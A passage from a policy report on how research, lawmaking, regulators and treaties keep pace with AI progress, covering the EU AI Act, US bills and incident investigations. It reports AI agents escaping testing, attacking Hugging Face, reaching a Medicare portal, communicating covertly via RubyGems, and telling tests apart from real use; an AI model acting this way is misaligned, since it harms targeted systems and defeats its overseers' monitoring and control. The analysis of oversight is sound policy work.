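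More research can also lead to less understanding. *Desiderata of good problems to hand off to AIs* gives the example of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Many researchers entered the field and could easily get interesting results by explaining 40 to 60% of some behaviour, even if the parts that matter for safety lie in the last 1%. Other researchers had to push back to correct this.

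### Researchers, reviewers and trials

A commenter on the UK note pointed out that someone must be able to understand and verify an entire alignment solution. Training such people takes years. News about AI attracts recruits, so if a striking product comes out three months earlier, the people it inspires arrive earlier too. But students already in training finish when they would have anyway. If courses turn out 400 safety researchers a year at a steady rate, 100 fewer of them will be at work when a milestone arrives three months earlier.

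Peer review is also slow, taking about four months from submission to decision at the largest machine-learning conferences. This delays research less than it might, because researchers usually post their papers before review and companies can use a method the same day. Review matters more to outsiders, such as regulators who need to know which results to trust.

The table sorts the main kinds of safety work by how far they follow AI progress.

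| Kind of work | One-off shift | Faster pace |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing failures that have good tests | follows fully | keeps up, since a round takes hours |
| Testing new models for known dangers | follows fully | keeps up while tests stay short |
| Long trials of agents in real use | follow fully | fall behind |
| Judging the evidence on a whole model | follows, if people are ready | falls behind as evidence grows |
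| Basic theory | hardly follows | falls behind unless AI can do it |
| Training new researchers | follows in part | falls behind |

The entry for theory could change, because much of the serial time in theory is thinking time, which an AI system that thinks faster than a person could shorten. People would still have to judge whether the AI's concepts were the right ones. Faster thinking would do much less to shorten a trial that requires observing an agent at work for six months.

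If AI can be safe without new theory, most of the remaining work is highly responsive, and a one-off shift does little harm. If new theory is indispensable, success on the other rows can't make up for missing theory, because people aren't ready until the last necessary piece arrives. The two sides disagree mainly about how much theory is necessary. The Anthropic experiments can't settle this, since they deliberately covered only failures that people already know how to measure.

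## How long does it take to make a law on AI?

A general law on AI takes years to make. The European Union's AI Act came into force 39 months after the European Commission proposed it, and companies won't have to follow all its main rules until more than seven years after the proposal. In California and New York, recent AI laws took one to two years from a bill's introduction to the day its duties began. A few legislatures have passed laws within weeks of a disaster, but most of those laws were on other subjects and started from an existing draft.

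Estimates differ partly because people count different stages. Someone proposes a law, a legislature adopts it, it enters into force, officials write the detailed rules, and then it applies, meaning people must obey it. The last two stages can take longer than the first three. The lag that matters for safety runs at least until the law applies, and by Liu's definition it runs until someone can enforce it.

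### The EU AI Act

In the EU, the Commission drafts a law. The elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, each adopt a position on the draft. Their negotiators then meet until they agree on one text.

The table gives the AI Act's dates for these steps, taken from the Council of the EU's *Timeline* and, for the later stages, from ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. The last column gives the time horizon of the best METR-measured model available at each date.

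| Date | Stage | Full months since proposal | Time horizon of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act | 0 | 9 seconds |
| December 2022 | Council settles its position | 19 | 36 seconds |
| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on a text | 31 | 9 minutes |
| August 2024 | Act enters into force | 39 | 19 minutes |
| August 2025 | Duties start for general-purpose models | 51 | 2 hours |
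| August 2026 | Commission can enforce those duties | 63 | at least 16 hours |
| December 2027 | Duties start for high-risk uses such as hiring | 79 | not yet known |
| August 2028 | Duties start for high-risk AI inside products | 87 | not yet known |

The horizons up to August 2024 come from *AI Doubling Rate*, a course page that reproduces METR's original series. The later ones use METR's larger task set, which gives somewhat different values for the same models. The August 2026 figure is a lower bound because METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. If the horizon was 16 hours in August 2026 and doubles every four to seven months, AI will be able to do tasks that take people two to six working weeks when the hiring rules start, and one to six working months when the product rules start.

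These numbers matter little for some of what the Act covers. A program that sorts job applications can discriminate whether the best AI works for nine seconds or sixteen hours, and the rules on hiring would have been useful in 2021. The gap matters most for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of work and become more dangerous as their abilities grow.

The Commission's proposal did not set out rules for general-purpose AI models. According to the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act*, the Council added provisions on general-purpose AI in its position of December 2022, and Parliament added a layered set of rules in June 2023 that covered models like the one behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, 32 months before the duties started and 44 months before the Commission could fine companies for ignoring them. Providers of models already on the market in August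 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

If ChatGPT had come out three months earlier, the Act's rules for models like it would probably not have arrived any sooner, because they were part of a bill already under way, which Parliament wanted to finish before the European elections of June 2024. If it had come out a year later, negotiators might have finished the Act without those rules. So AI progress affected the Act's content, but the responsiveness of its finishing date was close to 0.

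The AI Act was slow even by EU standards. It passed at first reading, as 86% of proposals did in the 2019–2024 term, but took 37 months to get the Council's final approval. Laws agreed at first reading in that term took 17 months on average, and those that needed a second reading took 39, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2024). For the AI Act, the Council took 19 months just to settle its position, and Parliament took about 26.

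Almost eight of the 39 months came after the negotiators had agreed, while lawyers and translators finished the text, both institutions voted, and the EU published the result. This stage can be shorter, since two years later the EU completed the same steps in under three months.

### The postponement of 2026

The quicker law was the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act, chiefly to postpone some of it. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI inside regulated products such as toys and medical devices. The Omnibus postponed the first date by 16 months and the second by 12. Its preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards, which companies need in order to show that they comply, and to countries that were late in setting up their national authorities.

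The Commission proposed the Omnibus on 19 November 2025. Parliament adopted its position in March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Negotiators agreed on 7 May, and the law took effect on 27 July, eight months after the proposal and six days before the first postponed duties would have started. The text was short, few members opposed it, and a missed deadline would have left companies with duties they had no agreed way to meet.

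Here a fixed date made lawmakers faster, and that date did not depend on how good AI was in 2026. The date also led to a delay in the rules. At one doubling every four months, the delay allows four more doublings before the rules on hiring apply.

But Parliament and the Council also used the Omnibus to ban AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse. The ban starts on 2 December 2026, about eight months after Parliament adopted its position. The harm was well known, hardly anyone defended it, and the ban could be added to a bill that already had to pass by August.

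A type of high-risk system that a company has lawfully put on the market before the duties start can stay on sale without meeting them, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. If AI products arrive three months earlier and the start date stays the same, companies can bring more of them to market before the duties start. Some products would lose the exemption as companies updated them, and faster progress would also make those updates more frequent.

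### American states

California's first attempt at a law on frontier models was SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to test them for catastrophic risks and keep the means to shut them down. The legislature passed it that August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Wiener introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, in January 2025. It requires developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

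SB 53 therefore took about twelve months, or almost 23 counting from SB 1047. The veto added a year because a California bill that fails in September has to start again in the next session.

New York's RAISE Act sets similar duties for the developers of the largest models. Legislators introduced it in March 2025 and passed it in June. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, about 22 months after its introduction. In Illinois, SB 315 became law in July 2026, but the independent audits it requires don't start until 2028. Legislators choose such delays, which were three months in California and a year in New York, to give companies time to prepare.

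States can also retreat from AI laws they have passed. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, postponed its start from February to June 2026, and replaced it before it took effect. The replacement, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2026, centers on notices to the public. According to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), the privacy group EPIC complained that the new law dropped many important safety and testing requirements. Colorado would look like one of the quickest states if we counted only the date of the first signature.

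Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that a trade group for technology companies counted 1,134 state bills on AI in 2025, of which 131, about one in nine, became law. Still, fifty legislatures are much more likely than one to pass some law in a given year, and a speedup of AI harms people less if at least the states where the developers are based have acted.

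### Congress

As of December 2026 the United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI. The House bill closest to becoming one is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which covers developers who train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described an earlier draft from the same two members that would have overridden state laws for three years.

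A ban on state AI rules for a set number of years runs on calendar time, so if AI progress speeds up, more of it happens while states cannot respond. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that the Utah state representative Doug Fiefia objected to such a ban at a panel in December, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI". In November, Trahan proposed letting state laws stand where they protect people better than the federal law.

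The bill has little time left, because any bill that Congress hasn't passed lapses when the two-year Congress ends, next on 3 January 2027. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that some incoming committee leaders are already lobbying against a special panel on AI because it would take subjects away from their own committees.

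A lapsed bill can become law soon after it is reintroduced. The TAKE IT DOWN Act is a narrow federal law against publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. It passed the Senate in December 2024 but lapsed weeks later. Its sponsors reintroduced it in January 2025, and President Trump signed it in May. Platforms then had a year to set up a procedure for removing the images. The FRONTIER Act might follow the same path, though the dispute over state laws makes it much harder to agree on.

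The president can act faster than Congress because an executive order needs no vote. In December 2025, Trump signed one that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, argues that a president cannot cancel state laws by himself. The executive branch can quickly direct its own agencies, but new duties for private companies generally need a statute behind them.

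### Federal rules after the statute

An American statute often leaves the details to an agency, which must then write rules. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that 16 federal rules it examined had taken about four years on average. The quickest took one year and the slowest nearly fourteen. In 2012 the office reviewed the workplace safety standards that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration had issued between 1981 and 2010. These took more than seven years on average, ranging from 15 months to 19 years.

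Legally required steps and White House review take up only about seven months of the four years. An agency publishes a proposed rule, usually takes comments for a month or two, and must then wait 30 days before the final rule takes effect, or 60 for a rule with large economic effects. The White House can spend about three months reviewing a draft. For workplace standards, the auditors heard that the rest of the time came from growing procedural demands, shifting priorities, and courts that expect the agency to back its decisions with strong evidence.

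So a determined agency could probably go much faster than average, though the sixteen rules were case studies and the workplace agency is known for being slow. Agencies can also skip the comment period if they show good cause, such as an emergency. If a rule on AI took four years, there would be twelve doublings in that time at the faster rate and about seven at the slower. This doesn't include the time Congress took to pass the statute.

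The FRONTIER Act and the state laws avoid some of this delay by writing developers' duties into the statutes themselves. When a law does rely on detailed rules, the time needed to write them depends heavily on the agency's staff.

### Laws passed within weeks

Legislatures can pass laws within days or weeks in a crisis. On 9 March 1933, during a banking panic, the US Congress received the Emergency Banking Act, passed it and sent it to President Roosevelt. In 2001 Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which widened police and surveillance powers, 45 days after the September 11 attacks. In 2008 it approved a $700 billion rescue for the banks 18 days after Lehman Brothers failed. New Zealand banned most semi-automatic firearms less than four weeks after a gunman killed 51 people in Christchurch in March 2019. In March 2020 the British Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act within six days of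 its introduction.

In each case, much of the thinking had been done before the crisis. Officials from the outgoing Hoover administration had prepared much of the banking law. The Justice Department had wanted many of the PATRIOT Act's powers for years. Treasury staff had written an outline of a bank rescue in April 2008, five months before Lehman failed, and British officials had a draft bill for an influenza pandemic. In New Zealand, a 1997 government review had recommended banning military-style semi-automatics.

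These laws had more in common than having a draft. Almost everyone agreed on what had happened and that the government had to act, and the measures were simple to carry out. They gave money or powers to bodies that already existed, or banned objects that a police officer could recognise. None of them depended on a new technical test. A law on dangerous AI abilities might need one, and the lack of such tests held up the high-risk rules in Europe.

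The examples also give too favourable a picture, because all of them became law. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act the same month. A draft of the bill had been public since June. In September, *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI but no quick path to a law. Five months after the break-in, Congress had not passed one. The break-in was serious, but it killed nobody and did not settle the argument about state laws. A draft shortens the lag only if an event also produces agreement, and agreement depends partly on public opinion.

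A serious enough AI accident might well lead legislators to pass a law within weeks, and a uniform speedup could bring that accident forward along with the capabilities that cause it. The law's timing would then depend on when AI reaches those capabilities, plus a lag of weeks. Legislators would need a draft ready before the accident, because a law they improvise in a week may be a bad one.

### Dates, events and bargaining

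The steps of lawmaking wait for different things, and a one-off shift of three months affects them differently.

| Step | What it waits for | Effect of AI arriving three months earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that a law has already scheduled | a printed date | none, so people lose three months |
| End of a Congress or state session | the calendar | usually none, sometimes a whole session gained |
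| First bill after an accident | the accident | the bill comes three months earlier |
| Comment and notice periods | publication of a draft | they move with the draft |
| Agreement between parties or chambers | bargaining and political pressure | uncertain |

State legislative sessions are the clearest example of lawmaking that waits for the calendar. Utah's legislature meets for 45 days a year, starting in January. Fiefia withdrew his bill on AI safety plans earlier in 2026 and intends to bring it back in the next session, so it has to wait however much AI improves. Texas legislators normally meet only every second year. As with elections, the effect of a one-off shift depends on when it happens to fall relative to the sessions.

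The top row of the table matters more over the next two years. Most of the important duties that start by August 2028 already have dates: New York in January 2027, the EU's high-risk uses in December 2027, the Illinois audits in 2028, and AI inside products in August 2028. If AI progress comes three months sooner, these dates will stay the same unless a legislature reopens the law. When legislatures in Europe and Colorado reopened their laws, they did so to postpone or weaken the rules.

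Bargaining is harder to classify. The Council spent 19 months on its AI Act position because governments disagreed, not because the treaties required it. Under pressure, negotiators can settle a year-long dispute in a weekend, as they nearly did in the three days of talks that ended in December 2023. If faster AI progress also makes people more alarmed, bargaining may speed up somewhat, but companies with more to lose may also lobby more.

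### Does law always trail technology?

The pacing problem is the belief that AI develops faster than the law can respond. *The Moral Check* (Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali, 2026) presents a strong version, in which AI advances exponentially while institutional oversight follows linear processes. It connects the problem to a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new, governments could easily change its course but can't foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is expensive.

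Amin and colleagues review 130 studies of technical safeguards and developers' behaviour, but they don't measure how long any law took to make. The contrast between exponential AI progress and linear lawmaking is also misleading, because laws come in jumps, and a single law can cover a great deal of later technology or none of it.

The AI Act only partly fits the pacing problem. The Commission proposed it 19 months before ChatGPT, so the EU did not wait for the technology to spread. But the Act was still late on general-purpose models because the early draft was mainly about other things, which is an example of Collingridge's first difficulty. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls the modern version of Collingridge's dilemma the "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who act early may lock in measures that don't work, and those who wait for proof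 may leave people unprotected.

Passing the AI Act faster would not have helped by itself. Had it taken the average 17 months, it would have passed in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out and before the Council had settled its provisions on general-purpose AI. The EU would then have needed a second law to cover the most important AI systems of the next few years. The long negotiation gave Parliament time to notice these systems. This was partly luck, since a product released in 2024 would have come too late for Parliament to do the same.

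The lag can be short when legislators know the harm and agree about it, as it was for the ban on fake sexual images. The argument also doesn't apply where existing laws cover the harm. Fraud is illegal whether or not an AI system writes the letters, so no legislature has to act again when a better model comes out.

Some new laws work in a similar way. The duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply to the largest models, whatever those models can do. A developer that trains one must publish how it handles catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. If a far stronger model arrives three months early, the same duties apply to it three months early. Those duties may be too weak for it, and a threshold set in computing operations will miss dangerous models if better methods let developers train them with less computation. Strengthening the duties or moving the threshold takes another law, which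 has its own lag.

The pacing problem is therefore most serious for rules that name particular uses or abilities, and for disputes that no accident has yet pushed legislators to settle. To prepare for a speedup, legislators can write duties that cover future models and keep drafts of stricter duties ready, as officials did for bank failures and influenza. In 2026, the main obstacle in Congress was disagreement over whether states may go further than the federal government, which a better forecast of AI progress would not have resolved.

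## How fast can regulators build capacity and learn from accidents?

A government can assemble a capable team of AI testers in about two years, and it can start questioning companies within weeks of an accident. Changing a rule in response usually takes a year or more. A law like the AI Act has little effect until its regulator has staff, access to models, ways of testing them, technical standards and auditors.

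### Staff

Britain built up its AI staff quickly. When Ian Hogarth took over the government's AI taskforce in June 2023, the department responsible had one full-time frontier AI researcher. The taskforce had £100 million to spend and could pay well above normal civil service rates. It became the AI Safety Institute that November and is now the AI Security Institute. It had more than 30 technical staff by May 2024 and over 100 in 2025, on about £66 million a year. But it tests models by agreement with companies, because no British law requires them to hand models over.

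The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, began in November 2023. It had a director after three months and signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic after nine. After a year, it published results from testing a model before its release. Congress gave it $10 million for 2024. Hiring a federal employee took about 100 days on average that year. The director left in February 2025, after the change of president, and the new administration gave the center its current name that June.

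The EU has the strongest powers. In May 2024 the Commission planned to employ more than 140 people in its AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* puts the total at about 145 in August 2026, but only about 35 worked on the most powerful models. An AI researcher it cites thinks that job probably needs over 150, and EU pay scales make it hard to compete with AI companies for recruits. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives almost the same number for the unit. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, some of whom may already be counted in that unit.

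If the unit gained 38 people every year, it would reach 150 in about three years. AI time horizons would double nine times in that period if they doubled every four months. The policy group Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* More money could speed up hiring, but the EU's current long-term budget runs to the end of 2027. A more alarming AI product might persuade officials to fill some posts earlier, but it would not bring the next budget forward.

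A small staff doesn't prove that oversight is failing. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that safeguards may still be adequate while AI capability grows faster than people's ability to control it, and that a constant gap may already be unsafe. Only a handful of companies build the strongest models, so 35 people can read their safety documents, but testing those models independently is a much larger job.

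### Access to models and time to test them

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to request access to a model, order its developer to reduce risks, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover. In September it was still building secure environments for its own tests, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). It had also invited outside contractors to bid for work evaluating AI agents. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that a panel of 60 independent experts first met around the end of July.

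Meanwhile, testers have had less time before each release. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that one tester had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but that OpenAI now gave some testers only days. METR had about three weeks with o3, which OpenAI released that month. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which most large developers have signed, gives 20 working days as an example of adequate time for most tests.

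A one-off shift leaves this time unchanged. Under a faster pace, 20 working days take up more of the interval between models, so companies have more reason to cut them. Bengio and colleagues add that testing has become less reliable because models more often tell tests apart from real use. Testers therefore need new methods as well as more days.

### Standards and auditors

Harmonised standards turn general legal duties into technical specifications. In the EU, a company that follows them can presume that it complies with the law. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. By October 2025 the two bodies were aiming for the end of 2026, about 43 months after the request instead of the original 23.

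More experts would speed up the drafting, but several steps have to happen in order. The committee has to agree on a draft before the public comment period, which takes about three months, and has to deal with the comments before the Commission can assess the result. Companies and national delegations also bargain over the content. The code of practice for general-purpose models took less than ten months, partly because the AI Office ran the process itself and didn't need a formal standard at the end.

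The Commission originally proposed starting the postponed duties for high-risk AI once the standards were ready, and no later than December 2027 for uses such as hiring. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead, which give companies certainty. But if the standards are late again, the duties will either start without them or have to be postponed again. If AI progress came three months earlier, the standards and the dates probably would not move up with it.

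Auditing capacity can take even longer to build. A 2017 EU law tightened the checks that approved private bodies carry out on medical devices. Governments approved the first body under the new rules 20 months after the law entered into force. In 2023 the EU extended the law's deadlines to as late as 2028, partly because there were too few of these bodies. AI auditing would probably face similar delays, with fewer experienced people to hire.

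### The first requests for information

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and first used them 22 days later, when the AI Office sent companies formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they protect their models from theft, what access they give outside testers, and how they monitor models after release. The office asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

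The requests are legally binding, but according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, a company that ignores one risks a fine only after the Commission has sent a second request.

The Commission could move this fast because it had prepared. Since the duties started a year earlier, its AI Office had been discussing developers' practices with them in "technical compliance dialogues". But the law set the date when the Commission's powers began. If all AI progress and the summer's accidents had come three months earlier, the Commission would still have had to wait until August.

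### How an accident changes a rule

Institutional learning means that an organisation changes its rules or habits because of what has happened to it. After an accident, someone has to detect it and disclose it to people who can act, investigators have to work out the cause, and then someone with authority has to change a rule. The next accident shows whether the change worked.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and on 21 July OpenAI publicly said its models were responsible and shared preliminary findings (Gokmen, 2026, *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing, carried out cyberattack*). OpenAI had told the Commission before making that statement, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. On 26 August, about six and a half weeks after the attack began,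 OpenAI, METR and the research group Redwood published reports. Proposals to require a safety case before training came in late September. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular purpose.

The Medicare case went much more slowly at the start than the Hugging Face attack, which was public within days. An OpenAI agent reached a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June, but the government learned of it only in September. A hearing followed in October. A company under attack has a strong reason to look for the cause, but an intrusion that disrupts nothing may go unnoticed.

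The Medicare incident happened before the Hugging Face attack but came to light after it. If OpenAI had detected and understood the incident promptly, it would have had a few weeks to tighten its controls before the larger attack, though it is unclear whether it would have used that time well.

Other cases suggest that detection and disclosure are generally weak. According to etailment, OpenAI's models also used RubyGems, a platform for software developers, to communicate before the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had filed no formal report of this incident with the AI Office when Euractiv asked in September (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but isn't entirely clear about how serious they must be. Even a strict deadline usually starts when the company becomes aware of the incident, so it can't shorten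 the time the company takes to notice.

In November Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents have been doing. She also said that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

### How long an EU investigation might take

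On 6 November, almost four months after the attack, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about their incidents (Bloomberg dates the questions to October). It asked how many there had been, which had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that the companies' replies arrived on 24 November. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that formal proceedings could open that month or slip to January.

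The Commission's cases under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the largest online platforms, suggest how long a decision on the AI incidents could take. The Commission opened investigations of Apple, Meta and Google in March 2024, fined Apple and Meta 13 months later, and fined Google after 28 months, in July 2026. At that speed, a decision on the AI incidents would come between early 2028 and spring 2029, about 18 to 34 months after the attack. If AI time horizons kept doubling every four months, they would double four to nine times by then.

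It could take longer, because lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers a model that its developer is still testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who says the Act doesn't apply during testing but does once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The companies could challenge that reading in court. Herbosch (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the Hugging Face attack was reportable under the Act, but future incidents may not be.

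The formal decision is only part of the response. The companies changed their practices within weeks, and an open investigation may push them to do more before it ends. The formal process mostly determines what every company must do, including those that have had no embarrassing accident.

### Aviation and nuclear power

Aviation and nuclear power have some of the world's most experienced accident investigators. Under international rules, governments should publish a preliminary report on an air crash within 30 days and, if possible, a final one within a year. In practice, the timing varies a good deal.

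| Accident | First findings | First binding order | Lasting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air crash, October 2018 | 30 days | 9 days | about 25 months |
| Fukushima, March 2011 (US response) | 4 months | 12 months | over 8 years |
| Hugging Face attack, July 2026 | 10 days (from OpenAI itself) | none from the EU after nearly 5 months | none from the EU after nearly 5 months |

The Lion Air crash killed 189 people on a Boeing 737 MAX, a new type of airliner. Nine days later, the US aviation regulator issued an emergency order requiring airlines to give pilots instructions for the suspected fault. The order left the dangerous design in place because neither Boeing nor the regulator yet fully understood how pilots would react to it. In March 2019 a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157, and regulators around the world grounded the plane. The US regulator let it fly again in November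 2020, after Boeing had redesigned the software.

After Fukushima, the US nuclear regulator needed a year to order safety improvements at American plants and until 2019 to complete a general rule. This was slow, but the orders had already covered the most urgent points.

AI accidents should be quicker to investigate than plane crashes in some ways. Investigators don't have to recover wreckage from the seabed, and they can search the text that agents leave, which probably helped OpenAI, METR and Redwood to publish in six weeks. This advantage may not last, as the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Private research groups also depend on what the company chooses to show them, whereas aviation investigators have a legal right to the evidence.

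### Which steps move with AI progress

A uniform speedup has different effects on the steps between an accident and a changed rule.

| Step | What it waits for | Effect of AI arriving three months earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | a capability and a mistake | comes about three months earlier |
| Detection | monitoring, or a victim who notices | usually follows the accident |
| Disclosure | the company's choice or a legal deadline | usually follows detection |
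| Investigation | evidence, staff and legal powers | follows if the powers and staff exist |
| Changed rule | consultation, votes and court cases | follows in part |

AI progress brings accidents sooner, but it doesn't by itself make companies more willing to disclose information or officials quicker to agree on a rule. It may help investigators read the evidence, but it also increases the number of incidents they have to investigate, since more agents produce more incidents.

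### Does a speedup leave fewer rounds of learning?

A faster pace of AI progress leaves society fewer chances to learn from small accidents before large ones become possible, but a one-off shift mostly does not.

Suppose the first serious accidents happen 36 months before AI becomes capable of causing a catastrophe. If a regulator takes 12 months to turn an accident into a new order, it can complete three rounds in that time, each testing what it learned in the last. A one-off shift moves the first accidents and the dangerous capability earlier by the same amount, so the regulator still has 36 months and three rounds. If AI progress runs 1.5 times as fast, the gap shrinks to 24 months, which leaves time for only two rounds.

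This table of complete rounds shows how the loss depends on the length of a round. The first two durations are invented, the third is the shortest estimate for the EU investigation, and the last is for the nuclear rule.

| Response to an accident | Months per round | Rounds in 36 months | Rounds in 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company changes its own tests | 2 | 18 | 12 |
| A regulator issues an order | 12 | 3 | 2 |
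| The EU completes a formal investigation | 18 | 2 | 1 |
| A regulator completes a lasting general rule | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Regulators whose rounds of learning take one to two years are hurt most, because they go from a few rounds to one or two. Companies that learn in weeks lose a third of their rounds but still have plenty. The slowest processes lose no rounds, because they would have been too late anyway.

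There are two objections to counting rounds like this. Rounds can overlap, because a regulator with enough staff can investigate several accidents at once, though it still can't learn whether a new rule works until companies have operated under it. People can also learn from tests and near misses before anyone is hurt. The Hugging Face attack, for example, grew out of a test and killed nobody. If small accidents like it kept happening well before large ones became possible, even two rounds might be enough.

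A one-off shift does reduce the time for learning when a regulator isn't ready for the first accidents. Suppose its powers or trained staff arrive on a fixed date, six months after the first serious accident. If AI progress shifts three months earlier, the regulator misses nine months of accidents instead of six, and has 27 months left before the dangerous capability arrives instead of 30. With 12-month rounds of learning it still completes two, but with 10-month rounds it completes two instead of three.

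Regulators can also make each round shorter. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) proposes that public bodies review incidents, near misses and model updates on a fixed cycle, such as every quarter or half-year. Like Liu, Xavier also recommends agreeing in advance on responses that take effect automatically. With a quarterly review, an incident waits six weeks on average, and if AI progress speeds up, AI advances further between reviews. An automatic response removes that wait, but it needs a report to trigger it, and in the Medicare case the government waited three months for one.

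## How long do treaties take, and what shortens them?

A major treaty on weapons or the environment usually takes three to seven years from the first formal talks until it takes legal effect, and some take far longer. Talks go faster when few governments take part and they can use equipment they already have to check on one another. It also helps if someone has written a draft before a crisis makes the treaty urgent. Diplomacy on AI has so far mostly produced meetings and declarations.

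### Seven treaties

The table counts from the first formal negotiations to the signing and to entry into force, when the treaty becomes binding.

| Treaty | Formal talks began | Signed | In force | Years to signature | Years to force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban | October 1958 | August 1963 | October 1963 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | August 1965 | July 1968 | March 1970 | 2.9 | 4.5 |
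| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | November 1969 | May 1972 | October 1972 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | November 1981 | December 1987 | June 1988 | 6.0 | 6.5 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | March 1980 | January 1993 | April 1997 | 12.8 | 17.1 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban | January 1994 | September 1996 | not in force | 2.7 | nearly 33 so far |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | January 1982 | September 1987 | January 1989 | 5.7 | 6.9 |

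The United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty, which limited missile defences, and the INF Treaty, which abolished a whole class of missiles.

The starting dates are debatable. Diplomats in Geneva had discussed chemical weapons since 1968, and counting from then would add more than a decade to that row. The ozone talks first produced a general convention in 1985, and negotiating the protocol itself took only nine months, from December 1986.

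The list also makes diplomacy look faster than it is, because it includes only treaties that reached signature. Governments agreed in 1995 to negotiate a ban on producing material for nuclear weapons and have barely started negotiating.

### Checking that the other side complies

Verification, which means checking that the other parties are keeping a treaty, caused much of the delay in these negotiations. In the test ban talks, seismometers could not reliably tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. The Americans and British therefore wanted inspectors on Soviet soil, which Soviet leaders regarded as a licence to spy. By early 1963 the Americans had come down to seven inspections a year and the Soviets had offered three, but they never agreed on a number. The treaty bans tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's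 territory, but not underground tests.

Countries reached agreement sooner when the means of checking compliance already existed. The ABM Treaty relied on satellites that both sides were already flying, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's. In 1976, a group of seismologists began designing a monitoring network for a ban on all nuclear tests. Diplomats could build on that work when formal negotiations began in 1994, and they finished in under three years.

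Chemical weapons were much harder to ban, because ordinary factories can make many of the ingredients. In 1984 the United States proposed inspections of any site at short notice. When the Soviet Union accepted the idea in 1987, American officials began to worry about their own secrets, and the final rules let the inspected country limit what inspectors see.

Governments can negotiate a treaty faster by leaving out verification. They negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no system of inspections, in under three years, between 1969 and 1972. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for about twenty years.

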